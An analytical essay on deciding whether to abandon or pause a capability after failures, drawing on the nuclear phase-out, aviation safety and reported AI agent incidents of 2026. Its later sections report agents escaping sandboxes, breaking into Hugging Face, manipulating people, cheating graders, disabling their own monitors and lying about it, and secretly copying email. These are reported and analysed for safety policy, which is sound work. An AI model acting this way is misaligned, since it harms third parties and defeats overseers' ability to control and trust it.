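If a capability is at fault, it should fail even when people use it well. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where people used it both well and badly under the same conditions, such as the landings around Maleme.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre and faced a tsunami of about the same height, but it stood on higher ground and shut down safely. A commission of the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made, because the plant's owner and regulators had put off protective measures they knew it needed. This evidence counts more against how Japan built and supervised one plant than against nuclear power.

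Blaming a failure on how a capability was used is a weaker defense of the capability if the same people will probably keep using it badly. Fukushima's regulators also oversaw every other Japanese reactor, so Japan had good reason to stop those reactors while it checked them. Germany had different regulators and does not face tsunamis on that scale, so it could learn much less about its own plants from the accident.

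### What would the alternative have cost?

Germany nevertheless closed its reactors, and economists can estimate the cost because power companies keep hourly records. Before the accident, 17 reactors supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity. Within days the government took eight of the older ones offline for testing, and by May it had decided never to restart them and to close the other nine by 2022. It decided this without a cost-benefit assessment, according to the Toulouse School of Economics paper *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*.

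Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used machine learning to predict how much each German power plant would have produced each hour if the reactors had stayed open. They compared this with predicted output under the actual phase-out, up to 2017. Hard coal plants replaced more than half of the lost nuclear electricity, and most of the rest came from imports, gas and lignite. The extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

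They put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year, of which $8.7 billion was the value of the lives lost. The rest was mainly climate damage and more expensive electricity generation. They valued the benefits of lower accident risk and less nuclear waste at only $0.2 billion a year.

Several of their assumptions are disputable. They valued a life at $7.9 million, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses about $3 million for Germany. They also assumed that Germany would have built just as much wind and solar power without the phase-out, but Germany raised its target for renewable electricity after the decision. The table shows how the answer changes. The last two figures combine the study's own numbers.

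| Assumption changed | Estimated cost per year |
| --- | --- |
| None | $12.2 billion |
| The phase-out led Germany to build more renewable power | $10.4 billion |
| A life is worth $3 million | $6.4 billion |
| Accident risk and waste cost ten times as much | $10.4 billion |
| A life is worth $3 million, and accident risk and waste cost ten times as much | $4.6 billion |

The estimate of deaths is also uncertain. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from pollution monitors instead of reported emissions, the cost of the deaths fell from $8.7 billion to $4.3 billion, partly because this method counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant. In the journal version of the study, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) gave a lower range for the total, €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The campaign group WePlanet (2026) has a higher estimate of 24,000 deaths from the phase-out so far, but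 it assumes that coal replaced 98% of the lost electricity until 2023. In the 2020 study, coal and lignite replaced about 65%.

All of these estimates suggest that the closures were costly, but they do not prove that Germans misread Fukushima. An earlier government had already agreed to close all the reactors by about 2022, and the government in office in 2011 had only recently extended their lives. The accident revived a plan that many Germans supported for other reasons, such as the lack of a permanent store for nuclear waste. In a 2015 survey, 81% of residents favoured the phase-out. It was an overcorrection to what Fukushima revealed about German reactors, but the accident was not the only reason for it.

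Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that replacing nuclear power with fossil fuels in Japan raised electricity prices, so people used less energy and more of them died in very cold weather. They concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours small government, Neidell and colleagues counted 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. They estimated that cold-weather deaths probably passed that total within four years, but only if the whole country responded to prices as the places in their data did. The abstract of the 2019 paper's journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), omits the comparison.

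The comparison is also slightly off, because the shutdown might have prevented deaths in another accident but could not undo those that had already happened. If it caused as many deaths in four years as Fukushima did, it was justified on deaths alone only if a second accident of that size was otherwise almost certain in those four years. Even if the true number of cold-weather deaths was a tenth of the estimate, the chance of another accident would have had to be about 10%. But a count of deaths leaves out the more than 100,000 people Fukushima forced from their homes.

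### How many comparable events are there?

Some research suggests that organisations learn a great deal from a few failures. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit, where failures are hard to conceal (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). They related the outcome of each launch to the number of earlier successes and failures. Organisations improved more after failures than after successes, and they lost the knowledge gained from failures more slowly. How much they learned also depended on the size of the failure. If this is right, a leader who abandons a capability after its first failure does so just when the organisation is about to get better at it.

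Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, doubt the standard method behind such findings. They repeatedly simulated 1,000 attempts with a constant 1% chance of failure, so no learning was taking place, yet the method often showed strong learning from failure. Between one failure and the next, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of past successes rises. The next failure always comes at the end of this stretch, when the number of successes is highest, so successes seem to make failure more likely. The method offsets this by estimating that past failures make it less likely.

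In data on liver transplants in the United States, the standard method found apparent learning from deaths, but only about half as much as it found in simulated data with no learning at all. A simpler comparison, covering more than 111,000 transplants, found that when a patient died within a day, the next patient at the same hospital was 0.74 percentage points more likely to die that quickly. The usual rate was about 1.2%. The increase is uncertain, but learning would have lowered the risk. A hospital may need longer than the few days between operations to change its methods, so slow learning could still have taken place.

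The launch study's result is too uncertain to support a general rule that failure makes organisations better. Bennett and Snyder do not claim to have refuted the study, and its statistical controls may have reduced the problem.

In the airline study described earlier, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines improved after accidents, but improved after smaller events only when the danger was obvious. Luck could explain part of this improvement, since a better year tends to follow an unusually bad one. But it does not explain why airlines also improved after other companies' accidents.

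Airlines can learn from one another partly because the industry has a method for finding comparable events before anyone dies. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines did not hear about it. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake in the same place, and all 92 people on board died.

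In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect such warnings. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for similar cases and alerts the people who can fix the problem. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. NASA can then find that a report of one crew's embarrassing mistake is one of thirty about a confusing chart. The system cannot show how often a mistake occurs, because reporting is voluntary and people report some mistakes more readily than others.

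Investigators still have to decide which events belong together. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, cite European rules that require banks to add up computer failures with the same root cause, so several small ones can count as a serious incident. Grouping by cause is better than grouping by appearance, because two crashes that look similar may have nothing else in common.

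Events from another field are less useful for estimating how often something goes wrong. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics object that the technologies are too different. Hatz replies that a comparison can still provide useful concepts and warnings, and that a difference can itself be informative. That is a fair defence of borrowing ideas, but not of borrowing accident rates.

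### Have conditions changed for good?

A lesson that was right when leaders drew it can become wrong within a few years. Bombers flying by day without escorts suffered too many losses in 1939, but by 1944 the Allies had fighters to escort them. Changed circumstances can also make a temporary decision safe to keep, as when long-range missiles reduced the need for bombers in the air.

Germany's circumstances changed after it had closed most of its reactors. Deschenes, an economist who studied the phase-out, writes in *Out of phase* (2022) that Germany was getting 55% of its natural gas and more than half of its hard coal from Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine. The invasion made it much more expensive to do without nuclear power. South Korea paused its own phase-out over concerns about energy security. Germany kept its last three reactors running for a few extra months and closed them in April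 2023. By then most of the others had been shut for years, and their owners were dismantling them.

Nobody in 2011 could have predicted the invasion with confidence, but leaders can ask how hard a decision will be to undo if circumstances change. Restarting a closed reactor is expensive, and it becomes impossible once the reactor is dismantled, so closing reactors permanently calls for stronger evidence than switching them off for tests.

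### Did someone without a stake investigate?

General Student helped to assess his own battle, and General Swing chaired the review of a force that included his division. Aviation tries to avoid such self-review with international rules known as Annex 13. The country where an accident happens usually leads the investigation, through a body independent of the airline. The countries that built and registered the aircraft send experts, because outsiders may not understand it. Investigators aim to prevent the next accident and do not assign blame. Gomez and colleagues note that the same principle applies to investigations of near misses.

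Investigating without assigning blame helps because the people who know most about a mistake are often the ones who made it. A pilot who expects punishment has a reason to stay silent or to blame the aircraft, and a false account could cause the pilot's mistake to be treated as evidence against the aircraft. This approach protects pilots only partly, because courts in many countries can still prosecute them separately.

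An independent investigation can take more effort than most organisations would spend on a near miss. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, reports that a special commission went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews after the loss of the shuttle Columbia. Independence is also of limited use if nobody asks the investigators the right question. In May 2011 Germany's reactor safety commission reported that the country's plants were better protected against flooding and power cuts than Fukushima had been. The government had asked it how safe the reactors were, but had asked nobody to compare their risks with the harm from burning more coal.

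### Is there a condition for reversing the decision?

Germany made its temporary shutdown permanent after about ten weeks, without stating what test result would have let the eight reactors restart. Japan stopped all its reactors, but it created a new regulator in 2012 and issued stricter safety standards in 2013. The first reactor to meet them restarted in 2015, and more than a dozen have restarted since. The long wait did harm, which may have included the cold-weather deaths. But Japanese power companies knew what they had to do to restart a reactor, and the public could see whether they had done it.

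A condition for continuing or resuming an activity has to be possible to meet. A government that will restart its reactors only once they are perfectly safe has abandoned them, because no reactor can be perfectly safe. It also helps to state the condition before anyone knows which side it will favour, as General McNair did in effect when he ordered the Knollwood trial.

### What the test finds in the military cases

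| Case | The answer that matters most | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany after Crete | Landings away from the defenders had worked, and nobody set a condition for trying again | A pause in 1941 was sound, but giving up for good was an overcorrection |
| The Allies after Sicily | A full-scale trial tested the main doubt | Keeping airborne divisions followed the evidence |
| Heligoland Bight | Later unescorted daylight raids also failed | The change followed the evidence, though the RAF was slow to measure the cost of bombing at night |
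| Schweinfurt | Commanders knew that escorts were missing and resumed as they arrived | The pause followed the evidence |
| Mogadishu | The government judged the objective not worth more lives | Reasonable for Somalia, but too little evidence for a rule about other countries |
| Karbala | A better-planned attack suffered less, but jets could do the job with less risk | The change mostly followed the evidence |
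| Patriot | The fault lay in both the automation and the training | The Army corrected much of the first and under-reacted on the second |

### How bad could the next loss be?

Suppose that each use of a capability brings a benefit of 10 and carries a chance p of a loss L. A use is worth 10 − pL on average and stopping is worth 0, so the leader should stop when p exceeds 10/L. Stopping by mistake forgoes the benefit of 10, while continuing by mistake can lead to the loss L, so the larger L is, the less evidence of danger the leader needs to justify stopping.

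A good record is less reassuring when the possible loss is large. After n uses without a loss, a leader can be about 95% confident that the chance of a loss per use is below 3/n.

| Possible loss | Stop if the chance of it exceeds | Uses without a loss needed to be confident that the chance is lower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | About 30 |
| 1,000 | 1% | About 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |

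After 100 successful uses, an organisation has good evidence for continuing if the worst loss is 100, but very little if it is 10,000.

Jarvis and colleagues did this kind of calculation for Germany. They assumed that the reactors would otherwise have closed ten years later, which put the cost of the phase-out at about $250 billion over 21 years. The highest estimate for the cost of Fukushima was about $750 billion, so the closures would pay for themselves only if the chance of such an accident in Germany over that period was above one in three. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's reactors together have a 50% chance of an accident at least that large every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of those reactors, so if they were of average safety, the chance of one in Germany over 21 years was at most about 1%. Even with the lowest phase-out cost in the published version,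 the chance would have to be roughly 10%.

A nuclear accident in Germany could cost more than Fukushima, where the wind blew much of the fallout out to sea. But to justify the reactor closures, an accident with a 1% chance of happening would have to cost about $25 trillion, more than 30 times the highest estimate for Fukushima.

The rule can also favour stopping after a fairly small loss. Suppose an accident costs an organisation 50, which it can easily afford, but investigators find that the same fault has a 0.5% chance per use of causing a loss of 10,000. The expected loss from each use is then 50, five times the benefit. Giving up the capability therefore follows the evidence, though it will seem an overcorrection to someone who looks only at the damage so far.

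If the next loss would end the organisation, L has to include everything the organisation would have achieved afterwards. Unlike a hospital that learns from a death and treats the next patient better, a bankrupt company cannot use what it learned. Gomez and colleagues treat irreversible harm as a separate reason for raising the alarm. They ask whether people can contain the damage, regain control, repair the systems and restore society to its earlier state. An event whose financial cost looks modest can still leave society hard to restore.

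### Could this rule justify giving up anything?

One objection to the rule is that anyone can justify stopping by imagining a larger loss. If L is 10 million, a one-in-a-million chance is enough to justify stopping, and hardly anyone can prove that a risk is smaller than that. A leader who already dislikes a capability could use the rule to get rid of it.

But p has to be the chance of the particular loss the critic has in mind, and very large losses usually need more things to go wrong. Raising L from 10,000 to 10 million strengthens the case for stopping only if the larger loss is less than a thousand times rarer. The critic should be able to explain how the event that occurred could have led to the larger loss, and which of the steps have already happened somewhere.

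Stopping can be dangerous too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strict precautionary principle defeats itself, because action and inaction both carry risks and it would forbid both. If giving up the capability leaves a chance q of the same loss from another cause, the leader should stop only when (p − q)L exceeds 10. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were therefore a weak reason to give up missile warning.

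Decision-makers can usually also add a safeguard instead of stopping or changing nothing. Suppose again that L is 10,000 and p is 0.5%, so that each use loses 40 on average. A safeguard that costs 2 per use and cuts p to 0.05% turns that loss into an average gain of 3, which is better than stopping. The rule supports stopping only when no such safeguard exists or when nobody can show that it works.

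These replies are weaker when nobody can estimate p even roughly, as may happen with a new technology. Reasonable people can then disagree by a factor of a hundred, and the rule will not settle the matter. They can still begin with measures that impose little burden. Under World Health Organization rules, a country must report a single case of smallpox at once, but it does not have to close its borders. Gomez and colleagues would raise the alarm before any harm occurs when there is little time to act, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when no single organisation can see both the danger and its effects. Such an alarm is much less burdensome than abandonment, so it needs much weaker evidence.

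## What did AI developers stop, change or resume after the near misses of 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, stopped some of their training and testing after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI also held back a model it had planned to release. Most of these pauses lasted days or weeks. Neither company gave up autonomous agents, and OpenAI released a more capable model in November. OpenAI mostly based its repairs on the evidence of how its agents had escaped. But it resumed training before outsiders had checked those repairs, and it could not explain why two agents then weakened the systems that monitor them.

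### The near misses

An *AI near miss* is an event in which an AI system crosses its intended limits and could have caused much more harm than it did. The best documented is the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the intrusion to May, when the company was training new research models on isolated virtual computers, many without internet access. Agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared service that supplied them with software, then used it to get online.

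In early July the agents' activity overloaded the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the notes, and restarted a test of how well its models could attack software. The agents soon found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. They went looking for answers to the test, and between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face using exposed login details and previously unknown software flaws. According to a complaint by California's attorney general, summarised in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), about 700 agents took part in the attack and Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the damage. OpenAI says the agents took only limited private data. The agents could have done far more harm, because they had also obtained credentials for databases and internal messaging.

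Anthropic disclosed three breaches in July and a fourth in September. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in all four, the company had mistakenly left models connected to the internet during cybersecurity tests. One model reached a real business whose name was similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems then installed.

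The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 actions in which models used social engineering, meaning they tried to manipulate people. Hindustan Times attributes 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts cannot show which model is more likely to do this without the number of test runs for each.

In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, all from June. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) describes an agent that found a cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it. A second agent entered an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. A third took hospital data from a government website that had at first blocked its request. The fourth connected to the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

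OpenAI also reported that two agents had weakened their own monitoring during internal coding jobs. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that on 3 October one agent took instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app as permission to switch off alerts to the security team. Three days later, another agent removed a monitor from a program it was working on and told the programmer it had not.

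OpenAI disclosed a stranger incident on 18 November. KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026) recounts that an agent in a training run was supposed to write a document about health and fitness but instead wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised address. The agent never ran the scripts, and OpenAI's automatic monitoring caught it.

### What the companies halted

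When OpenAI discovered the July intrusion, it stopped the advanced models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then considered each kind of work separately. It also locked away the research model mainly responsible.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused some reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a program scores a model's attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The company attributed the pause to the intrusion and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued throughout.

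| Trigger | What stopped | Scope | Length | Stated ground for resuming | Position by December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face intrusion and Astra's possible cyber abilities | OpenAI's reinforcement learning | The latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | Resumed under stricter rules |
| The same | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | One run | Until 28 August | Tested safeguards and more evidence of good behaviour | Resumed |
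| A research model's escape on 20 September | OpenAI's training and evaluation | Its most capable models | Five or six days | Confidence in additional safeguards | Resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's weakness at staying within its authorisation | OpenAI's release of that model | One version | No return announced | None for that version | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
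| Breaches during cyber tests | Anthropic's outside cyber evaluations and some training environments | The environments it considered riskier | Several weeks for the training | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* gave the date for restarting the company's largest run. Two days before that date, OpenAI had published its account of the intrusion and said the run was still on hold. Anthropic described its measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

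Accounts differ on what led to the September pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes it to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The second explanation is more likely, because the safeguards OpenAI added before resuming were meant to stop that kind of escape.

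In the terms used for the military cases, OpenAI carried on until mid-July. A team had noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand their significance. According to the California complaint, a monitoring tool also warned on 27 June that agents were searching for vulnerabilities, but staff assumed this was part of a test. OpenAI then suspended training in August and September and resumed under changed rules. Anthropic's measures were also suspensions, but how they ended is less clear.

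OpenAI abandoned only one version of one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's safety document, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That sounds like one of the faults that led OpenAI to abandon GPT-6.1, although the document compared the new model with GPT-6, not GPT-6.1.

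OpenAI stopped giving its most capable models internet access during training. Of the changes developers made, this comes closest to giving up a capability for good, but the restriction is narrow and the company can reverse it at any time.

### Did training reward the misconduct?

OpenAI thinks its own training probably contributed to the July intrusion. During one of the runs that produced the responsible model, agents increasingly cheated in complex ways, such as searching for hidden files or probing the limits of their tools, and training then reinforced this behaviour. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, explained in September that if the scoring program does not detect the cheating, the agent still gets the reward, which makes it more likely to use the same method again. This seems to fit one of the June incidents, in which, Financiarul reports, the AI model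 checking the hospital data task marked some answers as correct and did not consistently flag the unauthorised access.

Impossible tasks made this worse. The July test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the intrusion. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. In a July post, OpenAI described similar persistence in another internal model. Earlier models had stopped when they met a barrier, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way out of its isolated environment.

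The reward explanation is incomplete, because the agents gained nothing from most of what they did in July. Most already had the answer, but they had read the test's published code and believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this. Training could therefore have taught them a general habit of working around obstacles, but it did not reward breaking into Hugging Face.

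OpenAI has other partial explanations. It trains some agents to work together, and believes other agents carried this over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. The agents also trusted one another too easily. One stopped because it recognised it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but continued after another agent posted a go-ahead. Some agents read the same notes and refused to take part, so neither the training nor the shared notes made misconduct inevitable.

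OpenAI does not know whether the agents that weakened their monitoring in the October incidents were following instructions too eagerly or have a particular tendency to evade oversight. It said publicly, "We don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior." According to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, so they did not simply overlook them.

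The email scripts are even harder to explain by rewards, because copying somebody's email has no obvious connection with a document about fitness. The agent changed direction after replacing its record of the conversation with a shorter but accurate summary, a routine step in long tasks. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the cause was training meant to help models resist hidden instructions in the material they read. If so, a safety measure led to a different kind of misconduct.

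### How late the companies found out

Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eight days after its agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers and more than two months after the first note. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

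Other incidents took longer to find, including three of the four from June, which OpenAI found only in August or September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that OpenAI classed two of the four as critical. By then the company had replaced the model that used the cryptocurrency wallet with a more capable one. Investigators could still learn from the old model's behaviour, but they could not assume the new one would behave the same way.

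Late discovery also makes a system look safer than it was, because a near miss counts as a normal run until someone detects it. The manager in the earlier example thought there was a 20% chance that a system was unsafe. With the same rates of near misses and harm as before, the manager should lower that estimate to about 3% after 20 operations with nothing unusual on record. But if monitoring finds only one near miss in four, the manager should lower it only to about 12%. A manager who wrongly believes the monitoring is complete will therefore underestimate the chance that the system is unsafe by a factor of four.

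OpenAI was in a similar position when it planned the August pause. It knew a great deal about the Hugging Face intrusion but had probably not yet found most of the June incidents it later disclosed. If training was still rewarding undetected cheating during those months, the delay in finding these incidents may have made the problem worse as well as hiding it.

Detection seems to have improved since then. OpenAI found at least one of the two October monitoring incidents within days, and its automatic system caught the email scripts. But the improvement may be smaller than it looks, because any October incidents that take months to find would still have been unknown in December.

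The total number of incidents is in dispute. By mid-October OpenAI's public list had 19, most of them from May or June. The California complaint alleges at least 80 losses of control, of which OpenAI had made 27 public. OpenAI had no agreed rules for reporting such events until the autumn. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that the company admitted it was "past time" to define them. In September OpenAI published six incidents under a new framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

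The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, tracks reported incidents across the industry. It counted 11.3 a day in the month to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. But publicity about the Hugging Face story probably made people more likely to report incidents, so the count could have risen without any change in how agents behaved.

### Did the responses follow the evidence?

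By the six-question test, the evidence supports changing how OpenAI used its agents more than abandoning them. After the intrusion, the company measured how often a model attacked its surroundings during the July test, first under the original conditions and then with the instructions and software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT customers. The rate of attacks was as much as a hundred times lower with the customer setup. As with the landings around Maleme, the result depended heavily on how people used the capability.

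A hundredfold improvement may not be enough for agents that run very often. If one run in ten had led to an attack, the rate would fall to one in a thousand, or 1,000 attacks in a million runs. OpenAI also designed this comparison after it knew what had gone wrong.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's main fix, which is to require automated monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning and actions whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a severe alert, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The email scripts are better evidence that it works, because they were unlike anything in the July intrusion.

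But the repair depends on monitoring, which the agents weakened on 3 and 6 October. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, as thezvi quotes it, says that in some tests the new model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning. A safeguard that was adequate in August could therefore become inadequate without being changed.

OpenAI has described the effect of its response on its research only in general terms, as "great cost and delays." It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the work being monitored. It did not estimate what users would have lost from a longer pause or how much each extra week would have reduced the danger, so outsiders cannot compare the two the way economists did for Germany's reactors.

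In September OpenAI also set itself a weak condition for resuming training. It promised to restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, but outsiders cannot check a company's confidence. Its actions were more rigorous than its promise. The Straits Times reports that before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

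This exercise resembled the Knollwood trial in that the defences could fail it, and some did. But McNair expected Knollwood to fail, while OpenAI ran and judged its own exercise and wanted to get back to work. METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organisations that had already investigated the July intrusion, published a further review on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. Earlier in the year they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

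### Were the pauses too short?

The pauses were arguably proportionate. OpenAI identified how the agents had escaped, closed those routes and extended monitoring to work it had previously left out. It could not have closed every route, however long it waited. OpenAI also gave up something valuable when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Condon reports that it expects to "hit pause" again. According to Inc. Russia (2026), OpenAI responded to the California complaint by saying that every large developer faces these risks and the company should not be singled out.

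Critics point to what the companies stood to gain by resuming. The complaint quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a culture "that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days from listing on the stock market. Hindustan Times says that AI companies routinely call for a slower pace but never seem to follow through.

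Some people in the industry also think the danger is much larger than these repairs address. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and says his company does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. For someone who accepts that estimate, whether a pause lasts one week or six hardly matters compared with whether developers should build much more capable systems at all before they know how to control them.

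Developers were under commercial pressure, but this does not prove that the pauses were too short, because a company under no pressure might also have finished its repairs in two weeks. Revenue alone also does not explain OpenAI's behaviour, since shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed its next flagship release while a rival was preparing to go public.

The August pause was mostly justified by the evidence, because OpenAI had found a specific containment failure and kept its largest run on hold longer than its other training. Restarting in October looks more like an under-reaction, because six days was enough to test the barriers around the agents but not enough for METR and Redwood to check the results. Within the next week, agents disabled their own monitors, which showed that confinement was only part of the problem.

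Competition makes a longer pause harder for any one company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that developers should control their pace and promised to admit evaluators too. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns.

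Zuckerberg's example, like OpenAI's, shows that a company can delay a model without an agreement. But a company that acts alone loses customers to its rivals while their agents remain just as dangerous, so it has a reason to keep its pauses short. It can even treat the danger as a reason to hurry. In August, Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance the field and prepare for similar developments elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Amodei's proposal for coordination addresses this problem better than Zuckerberg's, although it depends on rivals keeping their word.

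Altman's promise about evaluators is an early test of that. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, and it can study only the models and training periods the two have agreed on.

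thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised, which was the access that employees have. The evaluators may still be able to tell whether OpenAI's repairs work. By the time Apollo's four months are over, though, OpenAI will have been training its most capable models again for about half a year.

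## Do AI near misses change what governments do?

The AI near misses of 2026 changed governments' plans more than their laws. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health website, Australia promised an AI regulator and compulsory incident reports, but it had decided to legislate before it learned of the breach. The European Union opened an investigation under an existing law, and the US government relied mainly on voluntary promises from AI companies. Most of the reporting laws apply only after serious harm, so companies can still keep many near misses to themselves.

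### The debate over warning shots

In debates about AI, a *warning shot* is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger visible. Some people who want stricter rules expect a warning shot to help their cause, because they think the danger from advanced AI seems too speculative for most politicians to act on and a serious accident would make it concrete. Alarm can make governments act faster, but it does not determine which policy they adopt. After a cyberattack by AI agents, for example, a frightened government could restrict AI development or buy more AI to defend its networks.

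The writer Gwern doubts that people will agree on which incidents are warnings. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, he argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone who already thinks the danger is exaggerated can call it a minor bug. His main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Sydney could not carry out its threats, so people shared them as jokes and soon got used to them. Gwern compares this to laughing at a small child who threatens to kill someone. Adults can laugh because nearly all such children grow up to be harmless, but nobody has that assurance about AI.

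Gwern's account fits the experiments in which people took the harmless outcome of a near miss as a sign of safety. But he goes too far in concluding that there will be no warning shots. Airlines improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, and an AI agent breaking into a government's computers is harder to dismiss than a chatbot making threats.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop companies from building AI far more capable than people, expect a bad response even to a real disaster. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a system able to overpower humanity would not make a clumsy mistake first. Any disaster people survived would therefore come from a much weaker system, and companies could blame something else. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon,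 for example, companies could blame the terrorist and say they needed to build better defences faster.

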